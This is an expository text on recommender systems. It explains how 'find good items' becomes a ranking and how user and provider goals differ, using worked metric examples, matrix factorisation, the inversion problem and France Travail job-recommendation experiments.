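# What counts as a good recommendation: the user's view and the provider's view

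## How "find good items" becomes a ranking

A recommender system is software that scores the items in a catalogue for a given person and shows that person the highest-scoring ones. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social networks to pick the posts in a feed. The user is the person who receives the recommendations, and the provider is the organisation that runs the system.

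Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the technique to Tapestry, an email filter that researchers at Xerox PARC developed in 1992. It let readers filter messages by other readers' opinions of them. GroupLens automated the idea in 1994 by finding people whose past ratings were similar to a user's and recommending the news items they had rated highly.

Recommender systems are usually asked to "find good items", but that doesn't specify what the items should be good for. A user may want a film that suits their lasting tastes, a substitute for the one they are looking at, or a film they will be glad they watched. The provider may want to make a sale or learn about the customer. Once someone turns one of these aims into a score, the system can rank films by it, and different aims can put different films at the top of the list.

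### From catalogue to list

Large recommenders usually work in stages, because a careful prediction for every item in a huge catalogue would take too long. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* divides the work into candidate generation, scoring and re-ranking. YouTube's candidate generator, for example, cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. Candidates can come from several sources at once, such as popular items, items the user's friends liked, and items similar to the user's earlier choices. The social network X published the code of its feed recommender in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the recommender combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform.

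A scoring model then gives each remaining candidate a score for this user. Because few candidates are left, the provider can use a slower model that takes in more information. Google's *Scoring* gives the example of a model that uses the user's viewing history, language and country, the time, and the video's title and tags to predict the probability that the user will watch the video. The system sorts the candidates by score. A re-ranking step may then drop anything the user has explicitly disliked or lift fresher items, and the top roughly ten items go on the screen. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes much the same sequence, in which the system gathers public content, takes in signals about what the user has engaged with before, and predicts what the user will find relevant.

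Finally, the system records the user's response, which may be explicit, like a star rating, or implicit, like a click or a purchase. Implicit responses are easier to collect but harder to interpret because, as Castells and Jannach point out, a purchase does not necessarily mean that the buyer liked the item. People also click less on items lower down the screen, so a film's record depends partly on where an earlier version of the system placed it, and the system uses that record in the next round of scoring.

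Castells and Jannach write the scoring step as a function *f*(*u*, *i*), which returns a number for a user *u* and an item *i*. The system recommends the *N* items with the highest numbers. In GroupLens, the number was a predicted rating, but it could also be the provider's expected profit or a mixture of the two, because the formula doesn't restrict what the number represents. Since the sorting is mechanical, whoever chooses *f* decides what "good" means in practice. Google tells its students that this choice can dramatically affect the ranking, and mentions click-bait and overly long content among the things to watch for.

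### Tasks and metrics

Researchers connected with MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota, made an early attempt to list the tasks people use recommenders for. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 2004) drew these tasks from the literature, working systems and interviews. Two of them already dominated published research. In "annotation in context", the system adds predictions to something the user is already reading, such as a predicted score beside each message in a discussion group. In "find good items", it presents a ranked list of suggestions, and the researchers called this the core recommendation task.

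The rest of their list had received little study. "Find all good items" came out of conversations with firms that run legal databases, whose users must not miss a relevant precedent and will spend a lot of time making sure they don't. "Recommend sequence" means choosing songs, or research papers for a newcomer to a field, that work as a series. "Just browsing" covers people who visit a site for pleasure, with no purpose in mind. The researchers also noticed users looking up their favourite films on MovieLens to test the system, and named this task "find credible recommender". It conflicts with the other tasks. A system that suggests only unfamiliar films may be useful but fail to win trust, since the list includes nothing the user already knows they would enjoy. Users also had different motives for rating films. Some wanted to improve their own recommendations, some enjoyed rating, and some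 wanted to promote a film to other people just before its release.

All of these are system tasks, meaning jobs for an algorithm. Researchers usually test an algorithm on old data. They take a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item, hide some of the known ratings, have the algorithm predict them, and compare the predictions with the real ratings. A metric turns the comparison into a number, and the right metric depends on the task. The average size of the error matters if the user will see the predicted rating, as in annotation, but an error about a film in four-hundredth place doesn't matter if the user will see only the top of a sorted list.

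Precision is the simplest metric for a list. It is the share of the recommended items that are relevant, which for film ratings commonly means that the user gave them 4 or 5 stars out of 5. If the system shows five films and the user likes three of them:

precision = 3 / 5 = 0.60

Herlocker and colleagues note that precision carries no information about the order of the items. The three good films could stand at the top of the list or at the bottom. NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes order into account. In its simplest form, each relevant item earns a credit of 1 / log₂(position + 1), so that the first five positions are worth 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. The metric adds up the credits and divides by the total that the best possible order would have earned. Suppose that the user likes only three films in the whole catalogue and the system puts them in positions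 three, four and five:

NDCG = (0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39) / (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50) = 1.32 / 2.13 = 0.62

If the same three films were in the first three positions, NDCG would be 1.00, while precision would stay at 0.60. When items have grades instead of a plain yes or no, each item's credit is multiplied by its grade.

Neither metric measures whether a relevant item was worth recommending. Jannach, Resnick and colleagues (2016), in *Recommender Systems*, give the example of a Michelin-starred restaurant. Most people who eat there may rate it five stars, but a traveller on a small budget may still be annoyed to see it suggested. Bread and butter suit nearly every grocery shopper, but recommending them will probably not increase sales. For several years, the Netflix Prize made predicting how much people would like an item the field's main focus. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars to the first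 team whose algorithm could predict withheld film ratings with an error 10 per cent lower than its own system's. More than 5,000 teams registered, and Netflix paid the prize in 2009. It later said there were much better ways to help people find something to watch than focusing on films with high predicted ratings.

### From goals to metrics

*Recommendations with a Purpose* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2016) gives the most systematic account of the aims behind "find good items", in a framework with four levels. The top level is the overarching goal, the general reason for using or running a recommender, which might be happiness or knowledge for the user and profit or growth for the organisation. The second level is the purpose, the specific benefit that a user or provider expects from the recommendations. The third and fourth levels are the system task and the metric. Users and providers have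 separate goals and purposes, but the framework does not distinguish between them at the two lower levels, because an algorithm that finds good items runs the same way whoever benefits.

Their example of a music service passes through every level:

| Level | Music service |
|---|---|
| Overarching goal | More revenue through long-term customer loyalty |
| Purpose | As many monthly renewals as possible, by keeping subscribers active and helping them discover new artists |
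| System task | Find artists whom the listener probably does not know yet but who match the listener's taste |
| Metric | Accuracy, surprise and novelty of the suggestions, together with subscription numbers from a live trial |

If the suggestions scored well for novelty but subscribers kept leaving, either the task did not serve the purpose or the metric did not capture the task, and the service could not tell which from the novelty score alone. Jannach and Adomavicius therefore want researchers to check new metrics against user studies or live tests. They also observe that on a film-streaming site the same task may represent entertainment for the user and engagement for the provider. Engagement here means observable use, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. More viewing is good for the provider, but it does not necessarily mean that the viewer is more satisfied, and a higher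 NDCG does not guarantee more viewing or more satisfaction.

They give two lists of purposes, as examples and without any claim to completeness. For the user, recommendations can:

- find items that match long-term preferences
- give notice of relevant new content, so that the user need not keep checking the site
- show alternatives to an item the user is looking at
- show accessories for that item
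- help the user explore or understand the range of options, which may make for a more confident choice
- remind the user of things already known, such as supplies to buy again or products viewed earlier
- improve a decision, by shortening it or by leaving the user happier with the result
- find something that a whole group can agree on
- make the catalogue convenient to browse, with no purchase in view
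- entertain, in the sense of a satisfying emotional experience

For the provider, they can:

- change what users do, for instance by guiding them to other product categories or away from best-sellers
- create additional demand through accessories and advertising
- raise short-term business results by promoting items that have high margins or are in stock
- make new and niche items easier to discover
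- keep people on the site for longer, which can bring in advertising revenue
- build loyalty and trust, and make it costlier for the customer to move to a competitor
- set the service apart from its competitors
- teach the provider about its customers
- make the site look lively and up to date

The two lists overlap more than they seem to. Accessories appear in both, and the user's list includes cross-selling as an example of why to show them, though that is surely the seller's concern. A shop that displays a case beside a camera may both help the buyer and raise its own revenue. In other cases the buyer's and seller's interests differ, which you can tell only from the purpose of the recommendation, not from the task.

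"Provider" has two meanings in this literature. *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) summarises an account that divides the parties into users, providers and system administrators, where the providers appear to be the people who offer the items. In Jannach and Adomavicius's framework, the provider is the organisation that runs the recommender. *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2022) avoids the ambiguity by using "supplier" for those who make or sell the items, such as artists, hotels or brands, and "provider" for whoever controls the system that recommends them.

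On a hotel-booking site, a hotel chain wants its properties to appear often, perhaps especially one with empty rooms that month. The booking site may prefer the hotels that pay it the highest commission, while the traveller wants the best match for the trip. Jannach and Zanker add society as another interested party, mainly for news and social media services large enough to affect public opinion. A shop that sells its own goods may have no outside supplier to consider.

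Research has measured only a small part of this. Jannach and Adomavicius reviewed the 63 long papers from two years of the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems, the field's main meeting, and found that about 85 per cent used at least one accuracy measure. About 20 per cent aimed at qualities such as diversity or novelty, and about another 20 per cent looked at business or domain measures such as click-through rates. Those figures are a decade old, but later counts show a similar pattern. *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Bauer, Zangerle and Said, 2024) reviewed 57 papers from 2017 to 2022 that were specifically about evaluation and so might be expected to use the widest range of measures. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) cites its finding that 32 per cent of those papers used a single metric and over 70 per cent used three or fewer.

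Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, examined 50 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in the same conference's reproducibility track. The most common metrics were NDCG and recall (the share of all relevant items that reach the list), and 19 papers used both. Measures of diversity or fairness appeared only occasionally. Papers that repeat earlier experiments are likely to reuse their metrics, so this sample probably makes the field look more uniform than it is. The three samples differ too much to show a trend, but nothing in them suggests that researchers now choose metrics according to purpose.

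Milano and colleagues make a similar complaint from an ethical perspective. They think "find good items" is too broad to be of much use in research until someone specifies the space of options, what counts as a good recommendation, and how to evaluate the system's performance. In an online shop, the options may be the catalogue, a good recommendation may be one that ends in a purchase, and the test may compare predictions with what customers later bought. For news, a good item may be a relevant one, with clicks as a proxy for relevance. A good recommendation is harder to define for a hotel site that aims to help people decide, because it depends on the traveller's goals and on how well the traveller makes decisions.

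The space of options can rule out a purpose before any scoring begins. Experiments on old ratings normally leave out items the user has already rated, since the aim is to predict the missing ratings. As Jannach, Resnick and colleagues remark, such experiments cannot assess the value of reminding people of things they have bought or enjoyed before, although that may be what people want in music and groceries.

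### One shop, six purposes

An invented example shows how much depends on the definition of "good". A shop rents films online, and a user has the page of one film open. Six other films are candidates for the space beneath it. The shop has the following estimates for this user:

| Film | Taste match (1 to 5) | Likeness to the open film (0 to 1) | Expected rating after watching (1 to 5) | Chance of rental | Margin (€) | In the genre the shop wants to grow | Uncertainty of the taste match |
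|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 | no | 0.3 |
| B | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.22 | 1.00 | no | 0.4 |
| C | 4.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 1.20 | no | 0.4 |
| D | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.15 | 2.40 | no | 0.5 |
| E | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.12 | 1.10 | yes | 0.6 |
| F | 3.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.08 | 1.00 | no | 1.4 |

The taste match comes from everything the user has rented and rated. The expected rating after watching is a forecast of the rating the user would give the film once it was over. The margin is the rental price minus what the rental costs the shop. The uncertainty is the likely error in the taste match, in rating points.

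If the purpose is to serve the user's lasting taste, the shop sorts by taste match, and film A ranks first with 4.6. But the user has a particular film open, which suggests a more immediate interest. Sorting by similarity to that film puts B first at 0.9, far ahead of D at 0.4. Film A scores only 0.2, so the film that best matches the user's general taste is a poor recommendation on this page.

For a satisfying experience, the relevant column is the expected rating after watching, where film C leads with 4.5 and film A drops to 3.6. A could drop like this if it had all the features of the user's favourite films but tended to disappoint people with similar histories.

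The shop's own purposes bring up the remaining films. For sales, it multiplies the chance of a rental by the margin to get the money it can expect from showing each film:

- A: 0.20 × €1.00 = €0.20
- B: 0.22 × €1.00 = €0.22
- C: 0.18 × €1.20 = €0.216
- D: 0.15 × €2.40 = €0.36
- E: 0.12 × €1.10 = €0.132
- F: 0.08 × €1.00 = €0.08

Film D comes first, although the user is less likely to rent it than A, B or C. The user may well wrongly assume that D is the film the shop thinks they would like most. The result also depends on how the shop measures "sales". If it counted rentals instead of euros, it would show B.

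The shop might instead want to change customers' behaviour by moving them towards a genre they seldom rent. E is the only film in that genre, so it comes first without any sorting. If there were several such films, the shop would need another criterion to rank them, most naturally the taste match or the chance of rental, since showing a film that nobody rents wouldn't change customers' behaviour.

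Film F ranks last for taste, expected rating and money, but first if the purpose is to learn about the user. The shop's estimate of 3.2 could easily be off by 1.4 points, so the user's real liking for F could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.6. At the upper end, F would equal A. The shop would learn a good deal about this user from a rental and a rating of F, whereas another rating for a film like A would mostly confirm what it already knows. Showing an item partly to learn how the user responds is called exploration.

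A standard metric can miss much of the disagreement. Suppose the taste matches are exactly right, and someone grades the sales ranking (D, B, C, A, E, F) by NDCG, using the taste matches as grades. The ranking receives 12.42 points of credit, against 13.14 for the ideal order (A, C, B, E, D, F), so its NDCG is 0.95, even though the user's second-worst match is at the top. The score is high because all six films have middling to high grades, so reordering them changes the total very little. Precision over the first three places is more sensitive here. With 4 as the threshold for relevance, the taste ranking has two relevant films among its first three and the sales ranking has one, so precision falls from 0.67 to 0.33. How much a change of purpose affects the score evidently depends on the metric and on the relevance threshold the evaluator chooses.

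The table uses convenient figures, and in a real catalogue one film would often rank first on several measures. Films that suit a person's taste are generally more likely to be rented, as they are here. A page also has room for more than one suggestion. The three best films for taste are A, C and B, and the three best for expected margin are D, B and C. A shop with three places to fill would therefore show B and C under either purpose, and would have to weigh taste against margin only when choosing between A and D for the remaining place.

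## Ranking by the user's long-term preferences

The film shop had a taste match for every candidate, and sorting by it put film A first with 4.6. A real shop has to estimate that number from ratings or past rentals, since the user has not seen film A yet. The usual methods assume that people who agreed in the past will mostly keep agreeing.

### Filling the gaps in a table

The shop starts with a table of its users' ratings. Most of the table is empty, because nobody watches more than a small part of a large catalogue. In this invented corner of one, the shop wants to know what Ana would think of film R:

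| | Film P | Film Q | Film R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | ? |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If the shop records behaviour instead of ratings, a filled cell usually holds only a 1, meaning the user rented or watched the film. An empty cell is then ambiguous, because the user may have rejected the film or never noticed it. Some systems treat empty cells as weak evidence of dislike and give them less weight than filled ones.

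GroupLens would have looked for users similar to Ana and averaged their ratings of film R. Matrix factorisation, which according to Castells and Jannach became the preferred method in the mid-2000s, describes every user and every film by a short list of traits. A film's numbers stand for how much of each trait it has, and a user's numbers for how much they care about it. Suppose there are two traits. Ana has the values (2, 1), Ben (1, 2) and Carla (2, 0), while film P has (2, 0), film Q (1, 2) and film R (2, 1). To fill the gap, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

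Ana's rating of film R = (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5

The same calculation reproduces all eight ratings in the table. For example, Ben's rating of film Q is (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5.

Nobody tells the system what the traits are. The designers choose how many there should be, and the program starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

sum of (known rating − predicted rating)² + a penalty for large trait values

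Without the penalty, a user with only a few ratings could end up with extreme traits that fit those ratings perfectly and predict everything else badly. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain that a trait may be recognisable, such as quirkiness or depth of character, or impossible to name. They also report that the method worked better than comparing neighbours in the Netflix Prize.

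The method has no data on a new user or film, so shops usually add other information, such as genre. Because a shop only needs the order of the films, many later systems adjust the traits until the films a user chose score higher than the ones they didn't, without trying to match the scores to ratings.

Basic matrix factorisation takes no account of time. Ana gets the same traits whether she watched her horror films last week or ten years ago. Koren and colleagues already had versions that let tastes change over time, and newer sequence models go further. They take a user's actions in order and predict the next one. Some process the history one action at a time, updating a summary as they go. Others use attention, a technique that weights each earlier action by how much it helps with the prediction. If a user has just watched two episodes of a series, a sequence model will probably recommend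 the third, whatever the user's average taste over five years. Castells and Jannach report clear improvements from neural networks on this kind of task, although they think that early enthusiasm led to some hasty comparisons and that the old neighbour methods remain competitive.

### What a taste match takes for granted

The shop treats the 4.6 as a fact about what the user wants. This is right only if the user's taste existed before the shop recommended anything, is stable enough for old ratings to be informative, and shows in what the user does. Economists call preferences "revealed" when they infer them from what people do, and "stated" when they ask people what they want. Matrix factorisation on viewing records uses only revealed preferences. Sequence models need less stability but depend even more on behaviour, because they predict the user's next action.

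Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, object that treating recommendation as the prediction of preferences ignores where preferences come from, how malleable they are and how much they depend on context. Whether a child likes a vegetable may depend on how it is served, and a recommendation may likewise succeed because of its presentation or because the user trusts the system. The recommender also chooses what people see, so a user who is shown mostly comedies will rent mostly comedies, and the system's data will then contain more evidence of a taste for comedy. Milano and colleagues doubt that a system can find out what is really good for its users while it shapes the choices it learns from.

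They also worry that people's preferences can be mistaken or inconsistent. Someone who keeps choosing sugary snacks over fruit may also care about their health, so recommending more snacks would satisfy the preference their choices reveal but work against the other one. Another worry is that the "user" in the table may not be a single person. When a family shares an account, the system infers one set of tastes from everyone's viewing, and satisfying those tastes may not benefit any one member of the family.

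A defender can account for context fairly easily. Castells and Jannach describe an extended scoring function, *f*(*u*, *i*, *c*), where *c* is the situation in which the system makes the recommendation. A restaurant can then score well in summer and badly in winter. Sequence models help with tastes that change, but neither method helps if the recommender caused the change.

The defender needs a different argument for that, and Milano and colleagues supply one. On the economist's view of welfare, satisfying a preference that people genuinely hold is good for them, however they came by it. Most tastes have outside causes, and a love of jazz that began with a friend's record collection is no less real. This seems right for many individual cases, but it is too generous as a standard for recommenders, because a service that taught people to like whatever it had in stock would meet it as well as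 one that found what they already liked.

Perhaps the better defence of recommenders is practical. Nobody can look through millions of items unaided, and any order a site presents them in will influence what people choose. Milano and colleagues accept this, and recommend auditing the influence and explaining recommendations to users instead of trying to remove it. They are less hopeful about working out what people would prefer if they were well informed and consistent. That would require comparing a person's choices under several presentations and knowing what the person understood at the time, which a recommender can seldom do. So the practical defence justifies having recommenders, but not treating a predicted choice as a measure of benefit.

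### The inversion problem

Even someone with fixed tastes can act against them. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. This works well for staples such as milk. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and has kept it in check by buying only small bags. Because these run out quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner now eats far more Doritos than they want to.

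An inversion problem, in their sense, is one where the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the data do not record directly. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure only how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires a physical theory of how sound travels in water. Inferring preferences from behaviour likewise requires a theory of how preferences lead to behaviour. Without such a theory, more data will improve predictions of what people do but won't reveal what they want. The problem doesn't arise if the provider only wants people to eat more, or click more.

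Their main evidence is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's Feed ranked friends' posts by how likely the user was to engage with them. In the United States, it systematically ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it did the same to posts by friends of another religion. This held even after the researchers allowed for how interested users were in the posts. Yet when asked which posts they would like to see, users seemed to value both groups of friends equally.

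Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the difference to quick, automatic behaviour. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. That comparison is only suggestive, because adding a friend differs from scrolling in many other ways. A laboratory experiment with an imitation recommender supports the explanation more directly, since time pressure seemed to increase the bias. People may still under-report a bias when asked about it, which would make their stated preferences the less accurate ones.

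The problem also affects the comparison between users that matrix factorisation relies on. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) point out in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that two people who visit the same places may feel very differently about the journey. A restaurant across town may be a good suggestion for only one of them, and their past visits would not show which one.

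### A job worth applying for

In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked with France Travail, the French public employment service, to try to measure how much a provider loses in practice by ranking on predicted behaviour. A job seeker, unlike someone renting a film, may not be able to get their first choice, so a job that matches their preferences well can still be a poor recommendation.

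In their model, a job seeker comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply. Each vacancy has a utility *U*, which is how good the job would be for this person, and a probability *p* that an application succeeds. Applying takes effort and rejection is unpleasant. Taking a job also means giving up the search for a better one. A vacancy is therefore worth an application only if its utility exceeds a minimum, and the minimum is higher for jobs that are hard to get:

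minimum utility = *a* + *b* / *p*

Here *b* is the combined cost of applying and being turned down, and *a* mainly reflects what the person can expect from continuing to search. The difference between *U* and this minimum is the surplus, *D*. People also have personal reasons for liking or disliking a particular job that the system can't observe. If *s* measures how much these vary, the value of showing someone the vacancy is:

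value = *p* × *s* × ln(1 + exp(*D* / *s*))

Bied and colleagues prove that sorting by this value gives the best possible list for the job seeker, provided that good recommendations don't make people choosier about where they apply. With invented constants (*a* = 2, *b* = 0.2 and *s* = 1), three jobs come out as follows:

| Job | Utility *U* | Chance of success *p* | Minimum utility | Surplus *D* | Chance of applying | Value |
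|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

For job 3, the minimum is 2 + 0.2 / 0.3 = 2.67, which leaves a surplus of 1.33. The value is then 0.3 × ln(1 + exp(1.33)) = 0.3 × 1.57 = 0.47.

Ranking only by how much the person would like the job puts job 1 first, ranking by the chance of success puts job 2 first, and the index puts job 3 first. Ranking by the likelihood of applying also puts job 3 first, but it puts job 1 second, whereas the index puts job 2 second. Most people in this position would find job 1 attractive enough to apply for, but nine in ten applications would fail. An application shows that the job was worth a try, but it doesn't show how much the person stood to gain.

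The index ranks job 3 slightly ahead of job 2 because a successful application there brings a larger gain. Ranking only by the probability that the recommendation leads to a hire would put job 2 first. That probability is the chance of applying multiplied by the chance of success, which is 0.07 for job 1, 0.30 for job 2 and 0.24 for job 3.

The job seekers in the model know their chances and apply exactly when it is worth their while, but a perfect prediction of their applications would still produce the wrong ranking. This is an inversion problem that doesn't depend on users lacking self-control.

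### Two experiments with French job seekers

France Travail's existing system uses job seekers' stated preferences. It compares what people enter when they register with each vacancy, scores every criterion from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average. Occupation and skills have a weight of 0.332 each, the distance a person will travel has 0.1, and the lowest wage they would accept has 0.066. Bied and colleagues tested a simplified version that always produced ten suggestions, because the agency's rules left about half of the job seekers with fewer.

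The other existing algorithm, which the research team had built earlier, predicts hiring. During training, it adjusts its scores until the job each person got scores higher than vacancies that did not lead to a hire. It describes the job seeker and the vacancy with 872 numbers each and combines them using a more elaborate version of the multiplication in matrix factorisation. Unlike matrix factorisation, it calculates these numbers from descriptions of the person and the job, so it can also score new vacancies.

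The two algorithms ranked jobs very differently. In a transport and logistics sample with 18,873 vacancies, the job ranked first for hiring ranked 2,027th on average for stated preferences. The job ranked first for stated preferences ranked 4,403rd on average for hiring.

In the first experiment, in March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. Each received ten vacancies from one of five algorithms, assigned at random. Two were the existing algorithms. The other three were mixtures that kept the vacancies with the best hiring scores and sorted them by stated preferences.

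Ranking vacancies by stated preferences alone did worst. People clicked on 4.2 per cent of the vacancies ranked this way and applied for 0.45 per cent. The click rate was 0.46 percentage points higher with the hiring algorithm and 0.64 points higher with the mixture that kept the top half for hiring. That mixture also came first when participants rated their first two vacancies out of 10, scoring 0.24 points above stated preferences. The differences in applications were too small to support firm conclusions.

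Bied and colleagues take this as a sign that both a job seeker's preferences and their chances of being hired matter. The experiment does show that the stated-preference ranking performed poorly, but it provides weaker evidence that a mixture is better than hiring predictions alone. The mixture's lead in clicks was only 0.18 percentage points, less than the standard error of either estimate.

They then built two new algorithms, one that predicted applications and one that still predicted hires but also used the separate parts of the stated-preference score and the predicted likelihood of applying. In June 2023 they invited 150,000 people to a second experiment, and 30,973 took part. It compared six algorithms, including a standard machine-learning method for predicting hires (XGBoost) and a mixture of the new hiring algorithm and stated preferences. The table gives clicks and applications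 as differences from the stated-preference ranking, in percentage points. The last column is the average value of the recommended vacancies according to the index, multiplied by 10,000.

| Ranking | Clicks | Applications | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | – | – | 0.32 |
| Predicted hiring, XGBoost | +1.00 | +0.22 | 0.83 |
| Predicted hiring, original | +0.75 | +0.09 | 0.85 |
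| Enriched hiring mixed with stated preferences | +1.14 | +0.22 | 0.99 |
| Predicted applications | +1.28 | +0.38 | 1.12 |
| Enriched hiring | +1.17 | +0.29 | 1.22 |
| Best ranking under the model | – | – | 1.35 |

The differences are safer to use than the underlying rates, because the paper reports a click rate for stated preferences of 6.1 per cent in one analysis and 2.2 per cent in another. Across all six groups, people applied for 1,752 of the 309,730 vacancies they received, or about 0.57 per cent. The application and enriched hiring algorithms led to roughly twice the application rate of the stated-preference ranking.

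The ranking based on people's stated preferences did worse than might be expected, perhaps partly because of the agency's weights. In a separate analysis of job seekers in transport and logistics, Bied and colleagues used people's applications to estimate how much each criterion mattered to them. Distance mattered about as much as occupation, though the agency gives it less than a third of the weight. The estimates are rough because only 869 people in that sample had applied for anything, but they suggest that the problem may be how the agency combines people's answers rather than the use of their answers at all.

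To calculate the values in the last column, the researchers first checked the model against the pooled results of both experiments. As it predicts, people were more likely to apply when a job fitted their stated preferences better and when they had a better chance of getting it. The researchers could not observe utility itself, so they used an equivalent form of the index that needs only the chance of success *p* and the chance of applying *q*:

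value = −*p* × ln(1 − *q*)

They estimated both probabilities from half of the participants in the second experiment and used them to score the recommendations that the other half had received. They then worked out which ten vacancies would have had the highest value for each person.

Ranking by predicted applications achieved 1.12 out of a possible 1.35, or 83 per cent. The enriched hiring algorithm reached about 90 per cent, while stated preferences reached only 24 per cent. Bied and colleagues therefore call the inversion problem modest in this setting. A provider that ranked by predicted applications would have given up some benefit to job seekers, but far less than one that kept the stated-preference ranking.

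The gap was modest partly because the jobs people were likely to apply for tended to be ones they could get. An application had an estimated 1.4 per cent chance of success for vacancies chosen by predicted applications, compared with 0.4 per cent for those chosen by stated preferences and 1.9 per cent for those chosen by the best ranking. If the vacancies people were most likely to apply for had been hard to get, like job 1, ranking by applications would have done much worse. Bied and colleagues warn that the gap could also be larger where recommendations more strongly affect what people apply for.

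The estimate also leaves out the kind of error that most concerns Kleinberg and Mullainathan. It uses people's applications to infer how much they would gain, assuming that they know their chances and choose sensibly. If someone applied out of habit or had an unrealistic idea of their prospects, the index would still count the application as evidence of a worthwhile job. The 17 per cent shortfall is therefore the loss from ignoring the size of the gain when people behave sensibly, and mistaken behaviour would add to it.

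The experiments also could not check the index against people's later working lives. The first produced three hires from the recommended vacancies, and in the second the hiring rate was around one in 10,000, too low to distinguish reliably between most of the algorithms. The model treats each job seeker separately, but if many people were shown the same vacancy, each would have a smaller chance of getting it, and the best list for one person would depend on what the system had shown everyone else.

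## Showing relevant alternatives

France Travail's algorithms start from what the agency knows about a job seeker. On a product page, such as a film's page in the film shop, the shopper judges any suggestion against the item they are already looking at, called the reference item.

A suggestion can be a substitute, which is something to buy instead of the reference item, or an accessory, which economists call a complement and which is used with it. Emory Business' *Why online recommendations make it easier to hit "buy"* (2021) gives the example of a coffee maker, whose page may show coffee filters or competing coffee makers. Which of these is useful depends on whether the shopper is still choosing a machine or has just bought one.

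A shop can usually tell substitutes from accessories using its records alone. Shoppers tend to look at several coffee makers and buy one, so competing machines share many viewers but few buyers. People who buy a machine often buy filters too. A list of products viewed together will therefore contain mostly substitutes, while a list of products bought together will contain mostly accessories. The separation isn't perfect, because some people buy two similar shirts at once and some look at filters before choosing a machine. A shop that wants only substitutes can restrict the first list to products of the same type.

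### Counting shared viewers

Suppose item Y had 50 viewers, 30 of whom also viewed the reference item, and item Z had 400 viewers, 60 of whom did. Z ranks first by number of shared viewers, but only 15 per cent of its viewers looked at the reference item, compared with 60 per cent of Y's. Z shares more viewers mainly because it has more viewers, so a shop that ranked items by the raw count would show its best-sellers on almost every page.

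A common correction divides the number of shared viewers by the square root of the product of the two audiences:

similarity of Y = 30 / √(100 × 50) = 30 / 70.7 = 0.42

similarity of Z = 60 / √(100 × 400) = 60 / 200 = 0.30

Y now comes first. The result is 1 if the same people viewed both items and 0 if nobody viewed both. The square root also limits how high obscure items can score by chance. If the shop ranked items by the percentage of their viewers who had seen the reference item, an item with a single viewer could score 100 per cent by chance. With the formula above, it would score only 1 / √(100 × 1) = 0.10.

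Unlike matrix factorisation, this method needs no history from the shopper, since everyone who opens the page can see the same list. The shop can calculate that list in advance. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, by Wan, Kumar and Li, describes how a US clothing and homeware retailer did this in 2015. At four every morning, software from IBM scored each pair of products using the previous 30 days of data. It counted how often visitors viewed both products in one visit, viewed the first but bought the second, bought both, or left the first in their basket and bought the second. It weighted these counts 70, 20, 5 and 5, respectively.

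Each product page then showed the four highest-scoring products from the same subcategory, so a skirt appeared only with other skirts. The subcategory rule and the heavy weight on viewing both favour substitutes. But the formula doesn't correct for popularity, so it could also have favoured items like Z.

### Good for the shopper, good for the shop

For the shopper, a good alternative fits better or costs less than the reference item. The shop may prefer one that costs more, or simply one that keeps the shopper from leaving the site. Suppose a shopper is looking at a coffee maker with a margin of €12. The shop has room for one alternative, either a cheaper machine with a margin of €9 or a dearer one with a margin of €20. With some invented probabilities, the shop can expect to earn:

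| Alternative shown | Chance of buying the original | Chance of buying the alternative | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | – | €1.20 |
| Cheaper machine | 0.08 | 0.05 | €0.96 + €0.45 = €1.41 |
| Dearer machine | 0.09 | 0.03 | €1.08 + €0.60 = €1.68 |

A shop may earn more by showing a shopper the more expensive of two machines, even if the shopper is slightly more likely to buy something when shown the cheaper one. Choudhary and Zhang (2023), in *Product Recommendation and Consumer Search*, model a firm in this position, which sells two substitutes with different margins and doesn't know exactly what each consumer wants. They call a recommendation biased if the firm deliberately passes over the product it expects to fit the consumer best.

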